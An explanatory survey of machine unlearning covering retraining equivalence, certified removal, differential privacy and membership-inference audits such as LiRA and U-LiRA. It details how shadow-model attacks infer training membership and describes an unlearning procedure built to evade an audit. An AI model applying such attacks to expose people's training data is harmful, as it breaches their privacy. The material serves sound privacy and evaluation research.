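The matrix M stretches the gap between the two models in the directions that the forget set's inputs span and leaves it unchanged in all others. Gradient ascent therefore never brings the models closer. With probability 1, the models differ from the start in the directions that M stretches, so the gap there grows exponentially.

Now suppose the forget set is B. Retraining without B leaves only stage A, so both models have the same target whichever order the developer used. Two models that are each within a distance r of the target are at most 2r apart, so if they are farther apart than that, at least one of them is more than r from the target.

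Suppose the model has one parameter, θ, and μ = 1. A contains one example with input 1 and label 1.00, and B contains one with input 1 and label 1.04. Each stage then moves θ halfway from its previous value to the label. Starting from 0, training on A and then B gives 0.50 and then 0.77, while training on B and then A gives 0.52 and then 0.76. Retraining on A alone gives θ = 0.50. With η = 0.05, M is 0.1, so the initial gap of 0.01 between the two models trained on both sets grows by a factor of 1.1 per step. After 50 steps it is 0.01 × 1.1⁵⁰, or about 1.17.

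By then both models are far from the target, at about −30.7 and −31.8. After seven steps, however, they were at 0.51 and 0.49, very close to the 0.50 that retraining gives. The theorem guarantees that the models eventually diverge. A developer who stopped at the right moment would have done well with either model, but could only recognise that moment by knowing what the retrained model looks like.

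With more parameters, there may be no right moment to stop. If the two models also differ by 0.3 in a parameter that the forget set's gradients never change, they will still differ by 0.3 after any number of steps, so one of them must end at least 0.15 away from the target. Such differences arise because the updates in stage A depended on the parameter values that stage B produced, and gradients from B alone cannot correct for that.

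### The same four stages in different orders

In practice, developers stop gradient ascent early, because long runs ruin a language model. To find out whether order matters within a few steps, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five openly available models from the Llama and Qwen families, with about 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. Each went through four stages:

- following instructions (4,000 examples);
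- facts about fictitious authors (4,000 examples);
- school mathematics with worked solutions (8,000 examples);
- refusals of unsafe requests, all starting with the same apology (4,500 examples).

The refusals were the forget set. The researchers trained four versions of each model, with the refusals first, second, third or last and the other three stages in a fixed order. Retraining any version without the refusals would repeat the same three stages in the same order, so all four share a target here too.

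Each version then went through one pass of unlearning with each of three local methods. Besides gradient ascent, these were Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) and a simplified variant, SimNPO. NPO multiplies each example's gradient by a factor that starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the response becomes less likely than it was before unlearning, which slows the damage. SimNPO drops the comparison with the earlier model. The *forget score* is the drop in the average log-probability of the apology and 20 rewordings of it, so a higher score means more forgetting. These are the scores for gradient ascent:

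| Model | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama 8B | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 |
| Llama 13B | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 5.33 | 10.08 | 8.14 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 |

The researchers used a smaller step size for the two largest models, which partly explains their low scores, so it makes more sense to compare scores within a row. In every row, the model forgot least when it had learned the refusals last, which Yu and colleagues call the *recency effect*. For Qwen 14B, unlearning even made the refusals more likely. The effect appears in 13 of their 15 combinations of model and method, and both exceptions are Qwen models under SimNPO.

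The order of stages also changed the side effects. Yu and colleagues tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before and after unlearning. With gradient ascent, the gap in accuracy change between the best and worst orders was 24 percentage points for Llama 13B and 28 for Qwen 14B. It was 47 and 57 points for the two smallest models, and 12 for Llama 8B. A developer who tests an unlearning method on one model may therefore learn little about its effect on another model trained on the same data.

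For Llama 1B and 8B, two versions with nearly identical initial predictions still diverged, so the versions did not diverge only because some started out more likely to refuse. Yu and colleagues do not settle why recent material is harder to unlearn, but they suggest that a model may fit its last stage especially closely because training schedules usually reduce the step size towards the end. The effect persisted under two such schedules.

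The evidence has gaps. To limit the amount of fine-tuning, the researchers repeated the main experiment with different random seeds only for Qwen 1.5B, where the ranges for different orders were narrow at first and widened as unlearning went on. Refusing is also a general habit, and unlearning a specific fact, such as a person's birthplace, might work differently. The experiments measure how far the four versions drift apart, not how close any of them comes to the retrained model.

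### Ways around the theorem

Yu and colleagues call retraining equivalence an "ill-posed target" for local methods, which seems too harsh. In their experiments, all four versions should end up as the same retrained model, and the methods fail because they have too little information to get there. The target becomes unclear when the order of the remaining stages is unspecified. If a developer deletes one of three datasets, training on the other two can still produce different models depending on which comes first. The training data alone do not determine which model deletion should produce, so the procedure A in the definition has to include the order of stages.

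The theorem covers only gradient ascent in linear regression; the evidence for the other methods and for language models is experimental. Yu and colleagues also exclude methods that use the retain set, methods that change training to prepare for deletion, and certified methods, which need stronger assumptions or more access to the model and data. They describe an "impossibility triangle" in which a method can use only forget-set gradients, work without knowing the model's training history, or guarantee equivalence to retraining, but cannot do all three. SISA does not meet the first condition because it retrains on data it keeps, and replaying a log does not meet the first two.

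*Revisiting the Past* (2025) presents another way to use a model's history, an unlearning method built on saved checkpoints. The method still worked when the model had seen the forget set long before the end of training. Checkpoints from after the model had seen the forget set were less useful, so a developer needs one from before. *Revisiting the Past* also notes that most benchmarks introduce the forget set at the end of training, where the recency effect makes forgetting hardest. Someone who downloads an open model generally has neither the earlier checkpoints nor the original data, and may not know the order of the training stages, so local methods may be their only way to remove something from it.

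## What does certified removal prove, and how far does the proof reach?

The certified methods that Yu and colleagues leave out of their impossibility result come with a proof. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, stated what that proof should show. With A, D and U as before (training procedure, training data, unlearning procedure) and x as the example to delete, U performs (ε, δ)-*certified removal* if, for every D, every x in D and every set T of possible models,

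$$\Pr[U(A(D), D, x) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D \setminus x) \in T] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[A(D \setminus x) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[U(A(D), D, x) \in T] + \delta$$

Certified removal requires that, for any set of models, such as all those that classify a certain email as spam, the chance that unlearning produces a model from the set is at most e^ε times the chance that retraining does, plus δ. The same must hold with unlearning and retraining swapped. If ε and δ are both 0, this is exact unlearning. With ε = 0.1 the chances can differ by a factor of about 1.1, and with ε = 1 by about 2.7. The small number δ allows for rare cases in which the factor is larger.

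Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a model was never trained on x and that the developer trained it on x and then removed x. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, inspecting the model cannot justify raising either probability above 73 per cent. The certificate therefore also limits membership inference, which means guessing from a model whether an example was in its training data.

The guarantee extends to anything computed from the model, including the text it writes. In the invented case of Mara Lind, a model retrained without document A still gives her birthplace as "Tromsø" with probability 0.7 and gives other answers with probability 0.3. Suppose the developer instead removes A with a certificate of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. The other answers then have a total probability of at most 0.3 × e^0.1, or about 0.33. The probability of "Tromsø" is therefore at least 0.67 (and, by a similar calculation,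 at most 0.73), so the certificate guarantees that the model will still usually reveal her birthplace.

### Why similar parameters are not enough

Guo and colleagues use a small linear regression to show that having unlearned parameters close to the retrained ones does not prove removal. Each training example has its own feature. Example 7, for instance, has feature 7 set to 1, all other features set to 0, and the label 7. If training starts from zero or penalises large weights, feature 7 gets a non-zero weight only if example 7 was in the data.

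Suppose an unlearning method shrinks that weight to 0.001. The model is then only 0.001 away from the retrained one and makes almost the same predictions. But the retrained weight is exactly 0, so anyone who reads the parameters can tell that example 7 was in the training data. In the definition, let T be the set of all models whose seventh weight is not zero. Unlearning produces a model in T with probability 1 and retraining does so with probability 0, so no finite ε satisfies the definition unless δ is 1. If both procedures added random noise much larger than 0.001, the leftover weight would no longer reveal that example 7 had been used.

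### One Newton step and what it leaves behind

Guo and colleagues built their method for linear classifiers, which training fits by minimising

$$L(w; D) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w^\top x_i, y_i) + \frac{\lambda n}{2} \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Here w is the list of weights, ℓ is the error on one example, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The error function has to be *convex* so that, with the penalty, L is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, w\*. Deleting an example changes the bowl slightly and moves its lowest point.

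Newton's method finds the new lowest point approximately. It replaces the new bowl with a simpler, quadratic one that has the same slope and curvature at w\*, and jumps to the bottom of that:

$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \lambda w^* + \nabla \ell(w^{*\top} x_n, y_n)$$

Δ is the deleted example's share of the gradient. H, the *Hessian*, is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss on the remaining data curves in every direction.

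The clinic estimates its patients' average age with no penalty on the weights. Its five patients are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 years old, so the estimate is 40. When the 60-year-old asks for deletion, Δ is 40 − 60 = −20. Each remaining patient adds 1 to the curvature, so H is 4 and the step is −20/4 = −5. The new estimate of 35 is exactly the average of the other four. Squared error is quadratic, so the Newton step is exact and needs no noise.

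In logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, the curvature changes as w moves, and the step misses slightly. The gradient at w⁻ measures the miss, since it would be zero at the true lowest point. With D′ as the remaining data, Guo and colleagues prove that

$$\lVert \nabla L(w^-; D') \rVert \le \frac{4\gamma C^2}{\lambda^2 (n-1)}$$

where C is the largest gradient that any single example can have, and γ limits how fast the second derivative of ℓ can change. They also scale each example's features to a length of at most 1.

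The proof first bounds the length s of the step. The penalty makes the curvature at least λ(n−1) in every direction, and Δ has length at most 2C, so s is at most 2C/(λ(n−1)). Over that distance, the curvature changes by at most γ(n−1)s. The leftover gradient is at most this change times s, or γ(n−1)s², and substituting the maximum value of s gives the bound.

For logistic regression, γ = 1/4 and C = 1. With λ = 0.01 and n − 1 = 1,000,000, the bound is 1/(0.0001 × 1,000,000) = 0.01.

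### Hiding the leftover gradient

Even a small leftover can point in a direction that gives the deleted example away. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random term b·w to the loss when they first train the model, drawing each entry of b from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If unlearning leaves a gradient u, then w⁻ is the exact minimum of the same loss with b − u in place of b. Retraining could have drawn b − u to begin with. When σ is large compared with u, the two draws are almost equally likely, so w⁻ barely favours one history over the other. The noise required is

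$$\sigma = \frac{c\,\varepsilon'}{\varepsilon}, \qquad c = \sqrt{2 \ln(1.5/\delta)}$$

where ε′ is the bound on the leftover gradient. For δ = 0.0001, c is about 4.39. With ε = 1 and ε′ = 0.01, σ is about 0.044. For a classifier with 1,000 features, b then has a length of about 1.4, and it can move the solution by at most 1.4/(λn), or 0.00014. A million examples easily outweigh it.

The leftovers from each removal add up. After 100 separate removals the bound is about 1, and σ has to be 4.4. After 10,000 it is about 100, and σ has to be 440. The developer chooses σ before training, which limits how large the bound can grow before the model needs retraining. Removing 100 examples in a single Newton step saves time but reaches that limit sooner. Because the method computes the curvature only once, the worst-case bound grows with the square of the number removed, from 0.01 for one example to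 100 for 100 examples.

These worst cases are pessimistic. On images of handwritten digits, a bound calculated from the actual data was several orders of magnitude lower, and the true leftover was lower still. Like SISA's guarantee, the certificate holds only relative to retraining with a modified procedure, which here includes the random term.

### What the Newton method achieved in practice

Guo and colleagues timed removal against retraining in four tasks:

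| Task | Part of the model covered by the Newton step | Removal | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the digits 3 and 8 apart | The whole linear model | 0.04 s | 15.6 s |
| Recognising scenes in photographs | A linear layer on public image features | 0.48 s | 124 s |
| Judging whether film reviews are positive | A linear layer on features from RoBERTa, a language model | 0.07 s | 61.5 s |
| Reading house numbers | A linear layer on privately trained features | 0.27 s | 1.5 hours |

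The scene classifier, trained on a million images, could support over 10,000 removals at ε = 1 if the developer accepted a drop in accuracy from 88.6 to 83.3 per cent. In the digit experiment, removing oddly shaped digits required the largest updates to the model, and removing typical ones required the smallest. This fits Feldman's argument that models memorise rare examples most.

In the film-review test, the certificate covers only the reviews used to train the last layer, so the test does not show certified unlearning for the whole language model. Guo and colleagues assume that the text used to pretrain RoBERTa is public and that nobody will ask for its removal. SISA has the same limitation when its models share a base model.

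### Streams of requests

Neel and colleagues (2021) adapted the definition to a whole forget set and to a stream of requests, where the guarantee must hold after every deletion. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) extends their version to models that keep learning new tasks between requests. Sekhari and colleagues (2021) let the operator store a summary of the training data in advance, and judged unlearned models by their performance on new data. *Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning* (2025) defines a related measure, *deletion capacity*, as the largest number of deletions that a training and an unlearning procedure can handle within a fixed tolerance. Roughly speaking, the scene classifier had a capacity of 10,000 deletions at a tolerance of five percentage points.

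In *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, Gupta and colleagues studied deletion requests that depend on the models already published. Such requests are probably the normal case for a generative model, since people tend to ask for deletion after seeing what the model writes about them.

### A private model passes without any change

Guo and colleagues borrowed the form of their definition from *differential privacy*, a standard for algorithms that process sensitive data. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set T of models,

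$$\Pr[A(D) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D') \in T] + \delta$$

Neural networks are usually trained this way with DP-SGD. At each step, it caps the length of every example's gradient and adds random noise to the sum, so no single example can have much effect.

Let D′ be D without the example x, and let the unlearning procedure do nothing. The definition of differential privacy then becomes the definition of certified removal. A developer who trained privately can answer a deletion request by leaving every parameter unchanged, and the certificate holds. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, no example can have a memorisation score above 0.095, so x had very little influence on the model in the first place. A developer who forges a training log also leaves the model unchanged, but has no proof that training with and without x produces such similar models.

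Differential privacy limits what a model learns from any one example, but not what it learns from many. A private model trained on a million medical records can learn that a drug raises blood pressure, and it retains this knowledge after any one patient's record is removed. That is the right outcome for the patient's privacy. But the certificate doesn't help someone who wants to remove a fact or a skill from the model, because an unchanged model satisfies it.

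Privacy is sufficient to meet the definition but not necessary. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and gives each new input the label of the most similar one. It is not private at all, but it can remove an example exactly by deleting it from storage.

### From one document to a hundred

If a model is private with ε = 0.1 for each document, deleting one document changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^0.1. For 100 documents, the limit is e^(100 × 0.1) = e^10, or about 22,000. If all 100 documents are about the same person, the private model could be almost certain to give an answer that a model retrained without them would give once in 22,000 attempts, and the guarantee would still hold. The true ratio may be far smaller, but the proof does not show that it is.

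The other parameter, δ, grows even faster. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) cites a standard result that for k examples, δ becomes k·e^(kε)·δ. With k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, this gives 22, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. To protect 100 documents as well as one, DP-SGD needs noise with at least 100 times the standard deviation. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on whether its unit is a string, a document or a person.

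Unlearning has one advantage over differential privacy because the developer knows which examples must be removed. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, unlearning cannot use this knowledge to fundamentally improve on differential privacy without stored side information about the training data. With full access to the data, unlearning can use less noise than differential privacy.

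### What changes at the scale of a language model

Guo and colleagues' proof requires a loss with a single minimum. A neural network's loss has many minima, and retraining without a deleted example could end at a different one, which a single step from the old parameters would not reach. They name this as an open problem.

The Hessian of a language model is also far too large to store or invert. For a linear layer with 1,000 features, the Hessian has a million entries. For a language model with a billion parameters, it has 10¹⁸, which would take up 4 million terabytes at four bytes per entry. The computation needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width.

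A single Newton step may not be enough even in linear models. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier theory implicitly assumed far fewer parameters than training examples, and it analyzes the case where both numbers grow in proportion. In that setting, one step followed by the necessary noise does not keep predictions close to those of the retrained model, even after a single deletion. Two steps do, as long as the number of deletions stays bounded as the dataset grows.

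Noise becomes a problem too. Suppose a developer can prove that the unlearned parameters are within a distance Δ of the retrained ones. Adding normal noise to every parameter then gives a certificate if, in the version that *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses,

$$\sigma \ge \frac{\Delta \sqrt{2 \ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, each parameter needs noise of about 4.8Δ, where Δ is the length of the gap the noise must hide. Across d parameters, the noise vector has a length of about 4.8Δ√d. That is about 300 times the gap in a network with 4,000 parameters and about 150,000 times the gap in one with a billion.

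Finally, these methods need the retained data. The Newton step uses them to compute the curvature, and *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) measures its method's compute in passes over them. Language models often see most of their training text only once, so a single pass can take about as much compute as retraining. Yu and colleagues consider it prohibitive to revisit even a small fraction of the data.

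### Certificates for small neural networks

Koloskova and colleagues remove the need for convexity and for a Hessian. Their main method, noisy fine-tuning, works as follows:

1. If the list of parameters, seen as a vector, is longer than C₀, shrink it to that length.
2. Compute the gradient on a batch of retained data, and shrink it to length C₁ if it is longer.
3. Take a training step, optionally pull the parameters towards zero, and add normal noise to each of them.
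4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the calculation gives the desired ε and δ, then fine-tune without noise.

We can see why this works by comparing two runs of the procedure, one on the original model and one on the retrained model. After the first step, the two models are at most 2C₀ apart. From then on, both runs use only retained data, the limit C₁ controls how far the gradients can push the models apart, and each round of noise hides more of the difference.

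This proof compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has also gone through noisy fine-tuning. Koloskova and colleagues use a weaker definition than Guo and colleagues do. It requires only that some procedure without access to the forget set would produce nearly the same distribution. A method that set every parameter to zero would satisfy this definition perfectly, so accuracy has to be checked separately.

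Koloskova and colleagues first tested the method on networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 parameters. They deleted a random tenth of the data, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. In one run on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell almost to zero during 30 noisy steps, then overtook retraining after about one pass through the data. It reached 50 per cent after 23 passes, compared with 30 for retraining.

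Koloskova and colleagues placed a small trainable network on top of ResNet-18, an image model already trained on public data, and left ResNet-18 unchanged. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, unlearning took 32 passes to reach 60 per cent accuracy, and retraining took 34. A version trained with DP-SGD never exceeded 20 per cent within 50 passes, even with a much weaker guarantee of ε = 50. They expect models with very many parameters to be harder. Their guarantee for repeated deletions covers only non-adaptive requests.

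In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) found that the difficulties already occur in models much smaller than language models. When they applied noisy fine-tuning to ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 88 per cent to below 20, and 300 further steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it.

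To address this, they divide the parameters into blocks and add noise to one block at a time. They also replace the worst-case distance of 2C₀ with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models. When they deleted one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, test accuracy was 83.4 per cent, compared with 86.1 per cent for retraining, and the procedure took 0.85 minutes instead of 46. But to estimate the distance, they trained ten pairs of models, leaving the deleted data out of one model in each pair. The certificate is valid only if this estimate is correct, and a developer who cannot afford to retrain a language model even once cannot make the estimate this way.

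### Why a proof has to use the model's history

Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, proves that a method that worked without such estimates for any model, however the developer trained it, would defeat the purpose. Any training procedure can be altered to output a blank model whenever the data contain one special example, x\*. A certificate that is valid for every training procedure must also cover the altered one.

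Removing F from the dataset D leaves the same data as removing F and x\* from a dataset that consists of D and x\*, so both requests must lead to nearly the same distribution of models. For the second request, unlearning starts from a blank model. Starting from the trained model for the first request therefore makes no real difference, and the method is, in Gunn's words, "essentially re-training in disguise".

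Dolgova and Stich reach a similar conclusion about noisy fine-tuning. If the guarantee holds for any starting point, it holds for an untrained network, which must end up about as accurate as the original model after the same number of noisy fine-tuning steps. If this took fewer steps than retraining, the developer would have found a faster way to retrain.

Gunn proposes to predict what the retrained model would have output, without producing an unlearned model. During training, the developer records how the parameters would respond if random combinations of examples counted for slightly less, including the higher-order effects of several examples together. The developer can later use these records to quickly estimate any output with chosen examples left out. Gunn proves that the error can be made as small as desired if the output depends smoothly enough on the weights of the examples.

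So far, the evidence that real models meet this condition comes from microgpt, a tiny language model trained on a list of names. Gunn deleted the 18 names that contain the letter "x" and predicted the model's error on the name "max". This took 500 records, each at least as large as the model. Gunn did not measure how the smoothness changes with model or dataset size. If the approach scaled, a developer could tell Mara Lind, before paying to remove document A, that removing it would leave the probability of "Tromsø" at 0.7.

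### Proofs and evidence for generative models

For full-size language models, the most direct way to get a certificate is private training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes DP2Unlearning, which uses differential privacy to certify that a deleted example's remaining influence is below a set threshold. According to the survey, the method's main limitation is loss of quality, especially for models trained on large and varied collections of text. The limit for groups of documents applies here too, so a low threshold for one document may guarantee little about a fact that appears in hundreds.

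Other researchers offer evidence instead of proof. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, argue that a provider should give the user some demonstration that deletion took place. They measure the average difference between the log-probabilities that the original and unlearned models assign to each token of a text. If this gap is consistently larger for the forget set than for the retain set, they call the deletion auditable. They tested eleven methods on Llama models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, and none did well on all four of their criteria: forgetting, retained ability, auditability and resistance to leaking which data had been deleted.

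When a method leaves too small a gap, Tiwary and colleagues train the model further to widen it, aiming for an average gap of 6 on the forget set. A gap of 6 makes a typical token about 400 times less likely than before. This drop shows that the provider changed the model's behaviour on the requested text, but not that the result resembles a retrained model. Retraining would leave a much smaller gap for a text like document A, because the model can also learn its content from the remaining documents.

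In the final system, the *original* model writes a draft. If the gap is too large, the system rejects the draft and has the original model try again with the rejected words blocked. The provider still runs the parameters that the forget set helped shape, so this is suppression rather than removal.

A provider can also certify only a model's outputs, which *The Unseen Threat* (2026) considers more tractable for complex models than certifying parameters. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) does this for image generators, with an upper bound on how often an unwanted concept still appears. Classifiers check samples for the concept, and the bound allows for both sampling error and the classifiers' mistakes. For sampling error, it uses a standard inequality, under which the true rate exceeds the measured rate by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2nε²),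 where n is the number of samples. A developer needs about 34,500 samples to be 99.9 per cent sure that the measured rate is no more than one percentage point too low.

Here ε is a margin of error on a rate, unlike in Guo and colleagues' definition, which also uses ε and the word "certified". The bound applies to prompts like the ones sampled, and it does not depend on what a retrained model would do. A model could receive this certificate without any change to its parameters if a filter blocked the concept perfectly.

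## Can membership inference show that data has been forgotten?

Most unlearning methods for neural networks come without a proof that they work, so developers need other evidence. They usually test the unlearned model with membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a record was in the training data. If the attack does no better than chance on the deleted records, the developers conclude that the model has forgotten them.

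Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) introduced these attacks for classifiers in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They worried that membership itself can be private information. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that your record was in the data also learns that you have the disease.

A classifier tends to be more confident about inputs from its training data than about new ones, but an outsider doesn't know how much more. Shokri and colleagues therefore trained *shadow models*, which imitate the target model but use data that the attacker controls. The attacker knows which records went into each shadow model, and so can label the model's outputs "in" or "out". A second classifier, the attack model, learns to tell these outputs apart, and the attacker then applies it to the target's outputs. The attack's median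 accuracy was 94 per cent against models that Google's commercial service had trained on 10,000 retail transactions, and 74 per cent against Amazon's.

Membership inference measures only what a model reveals about its training examples beyond what it reveals about examples it wasn't trained on. Shokri and colleagues deliberately excluded general patterns, such as a link between a visible trait and a genetic disease.

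### The likelihood-ratio attack

The simplest attack guesses "member" whenever the model's loss on an example is below some threshold. For a classifier, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested this attack in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, using a classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. The attack was right 60 per cent of the time overall, but only 48 per cent for the 1 per cent of images with the lowest loss, where its guesses should have been most reliable. A low loss can be misleading because some images are easy for any model to classify, whether or not it trained on them.

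Their own method, the likelihood-ratio attack or LiRA, corrects for this by asking what loss to expect for each particular example:

1. Train many shadow models on random halves of a pool of data, so that each example is in the training data of half the models.
2. For the example in question, record the probability p that each shadow model gives to the correct label, and rescale it to log(p/(1 − p)). The rescaled values roughly follow a normal distribution.
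3. Fit one normal distribution to the values from models that trained on the example, and another to the values from models that did not.
4. Compute the same value, s, for the target model, and compare how likely it is under the two distributions:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

5. Guess "member" if Λ exceeds a chosen threshold.

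Membership inference is a hypothesis test. In *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026), the null hypothesis is that the example was not in the training data, and the alternative is that it was. The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that no test with the same rate of false alarms detects more members than one that puts a threshold on the likelihood ratio. This guarantee applies to the ratio between two distributions over whole models, which nobody can calculate. LiRA replaces each model with a single number and assumes these numbers are normally distributed, so a better attack may exist.

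For text, the attacker can use a language model's loss directly. Suppose the attacker has two documents, a standard legal notice and an unusual news report, and wants to know whether the model trained on them.

| | Legal notice | News report |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss of shadow models trained on it | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average loss of the other shadow models | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Standard deviation in both groups | 0.1 | 0.2 |
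| Loss of the target model | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Likelihood ratio Λ | 0.6 | 1,800 |

LiRA picks the report as the likelier member, whereas a simple threshold on the loss would pick the notice, because 1.1 is lower than 2.2. Models that never trained on the notice tend to have a loss of 1.1 on it. For the report, 2.2 is one standard deviation from the average for members and four from the average for non-members. If each text was equally likely to be a member or a non-member beforehand, the probability of membership is now 38 per cent for the notice and over 99.9 per cent for the report.

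Raising the threshold on Λ produces fewer false alarms but misses more members. The AUC summarises this trade-off. It is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate (the share of members the attack detects) against the false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags). It is also the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If we repeated the test on many target models, the AUC for the notice would be 0.76. But with a threshold strict enough to flag only 0.1 per cent of the models that never trained on the notice, the attack would detect just 1.8 per cent of those that did. At the same false-positive rate, it would detect 97 per cent of the models trained on the news report.

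Carlini and colleagues argue that, for privacy, membership inference attacks should be judged by their true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. In their example, one attack identifies 0.1 per cent of people with certainty and guesses at random about the rest, while another is right about each person 50.05 per cent of the time. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first exposes anybody. On CIFAR-10, with 256 shadow models, their attack, LiRA, detected 8.4 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, while the best earlier attack detected 2.2 per cent. Average accuracy differed little, at 63.8 per cent for LiRA and 60.3 per cent for the most accurate of the other attacks.

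### From attack to audit

Ordinary membership inference tests whether a model was trained on an example. After a deletion request, the auditor already knows that the original model was, so an unlearning audit instead tests whether the unlearned model can be told apart from one retrained without the example.

This connects the attack to certified removal. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, adapt a theorem from differential privacy for the purpose. If an unlearning method satisfies the (ε, δ) definition, then anyone who tries to tell unlearned from retrained models must make errors at rates that satisfy

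$$\mathrm{FPR} + e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FNR} \ge 1 - \delta, \qquad \mathrm{FNR} + e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR} \ge 1 - \delta$$

where FPR is the false-positive rate and FNR the false-negative rate, the share of true cases that the attack misses. Suppose an attacker mistakes 5 per cent of retrained models for unlearned ones and misses 40 per cent of the unlearned ones. With δ = 0, the second inequality gives e^ε ≥ 0.6/0.05 = 12, so ε is at least about 2.5. Apart from sampling error, this attack disproves any claim that ε is 1. An attacker who is wrong half the time in both directions shows only that e^ε ≥ 1, which every method satisfies. A successful attack can therefore refute a claim of unlearning, but an unsuccessful one can't establish it, because a better attacker might have done better.

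Researchers nevertheless began to report failed attacks as evidence that their methods worked. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) reviews these audits. Some groups ran Shokri and colleagues' attack directly on the unlearned classifier. Others trained an attack model to distinguish the classifier's outputs on the retain set from its outputs on test images, then counted how many deleted images it classified as unseen. Still others trained the attack model on half of the deleted images and half of a test set, then tested it on the remaining halves. All of these audits apply one decision rule to every example, the weakness LiRA was designed to fix.

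### A false sense of privacy

Hayes and colleagues adapted LiRA to unlearning and called the result U-LiRA. For each example, it fits one distribution to models that trained on the example and then unlearned it, and another to models that never trained on it. They trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10's training images. From each classifier, they unlearned 40 different sets of 200 images, which produced 10,240 unlearned models, half of them shadow models and half targets.

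Before any unlearning, U-LiRA and the best of the older attacks were both over 78 per cent accurate. After unlearning with the two strongest methods, the older attack's accuracy fell below 55 per cent, which made the unlearning look nearly complete, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. The older attack still ranked the methods in much the same order as U-LiRA, so it has some use for comparing them.

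This is partly because the methods are designed to match averages. SCRUB, one of the two strongest, stops when the model's accuracy on the forget set is close to its accuracy on similar unseen images. By then, the model may have unlearned some images too little and others too much. An attack that pools all the images can miss these errors because the average looks plausible, while U-LiRA checks each image against its own expected range.

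Unlearning too much also reveals that a model was trained on an example. Suppose that an unlearning method raises the average loss on the invented news report to 4.0, with the same standard deviation of 0.2, and that retrained models average 3.0. If the target model's loss is 3.9, an attack that looks for low losses will classify the report as one the model never trained on. But a loss of 3.9 is about 22,000 times as likely after unlearning as after retraining. Hayes and colleagues observed this effect in PaLM 2, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses and 300 planted ones, some of which contained random characters. One method made the random strings hard to detect after two passes. With further passes they became easier to detect again, and by the tenth the attack detected them as well as it had before unlearning.

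The other planted texts contained made-up personal details or false answers, such as a claim that the moon is partly cheese. For these, U-LiRA's accuracy stayed above 80 per cent throughout. The researchers then designed an unlearning procedure to evade U-LiRA. It stopped training on each string once the string's loss had passed the level expected if the model had never trained on it. But the loss on many strings kept rising because unlearning the other strings affected them too, and U-LiRA was still over 75 per cent accurate.

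Unlearning could also harm people who had not asked for their data to be deleted, and an audit of only the deleted records would not detect this. After one method, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, the membership inference attack became more successful on nearly 70 per cent of the retained images. Hayes and colleagues attribute this to the extra training, which can fit the remaining images more closely.

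U-LiRA assumes that losses follow a normal distribution, but Hayes and colleagues show that unlearning can produce distributions with two peaks, which a normal curve fits badly. A model that passes U-LiRA could still be vulnerable to another attack.

### An unlearning competition

Triantafillou, Kairouz and their fellow organisers took this problem seriously when they ran the first large public contest in unlearning at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, from September to November 2023. The 1,121 teams that entered had to remove the influence of some people's data from a model trained to guess people's ages from photographs of their faces. Their methods had to run in roughly a fifth of the time retraining would take.

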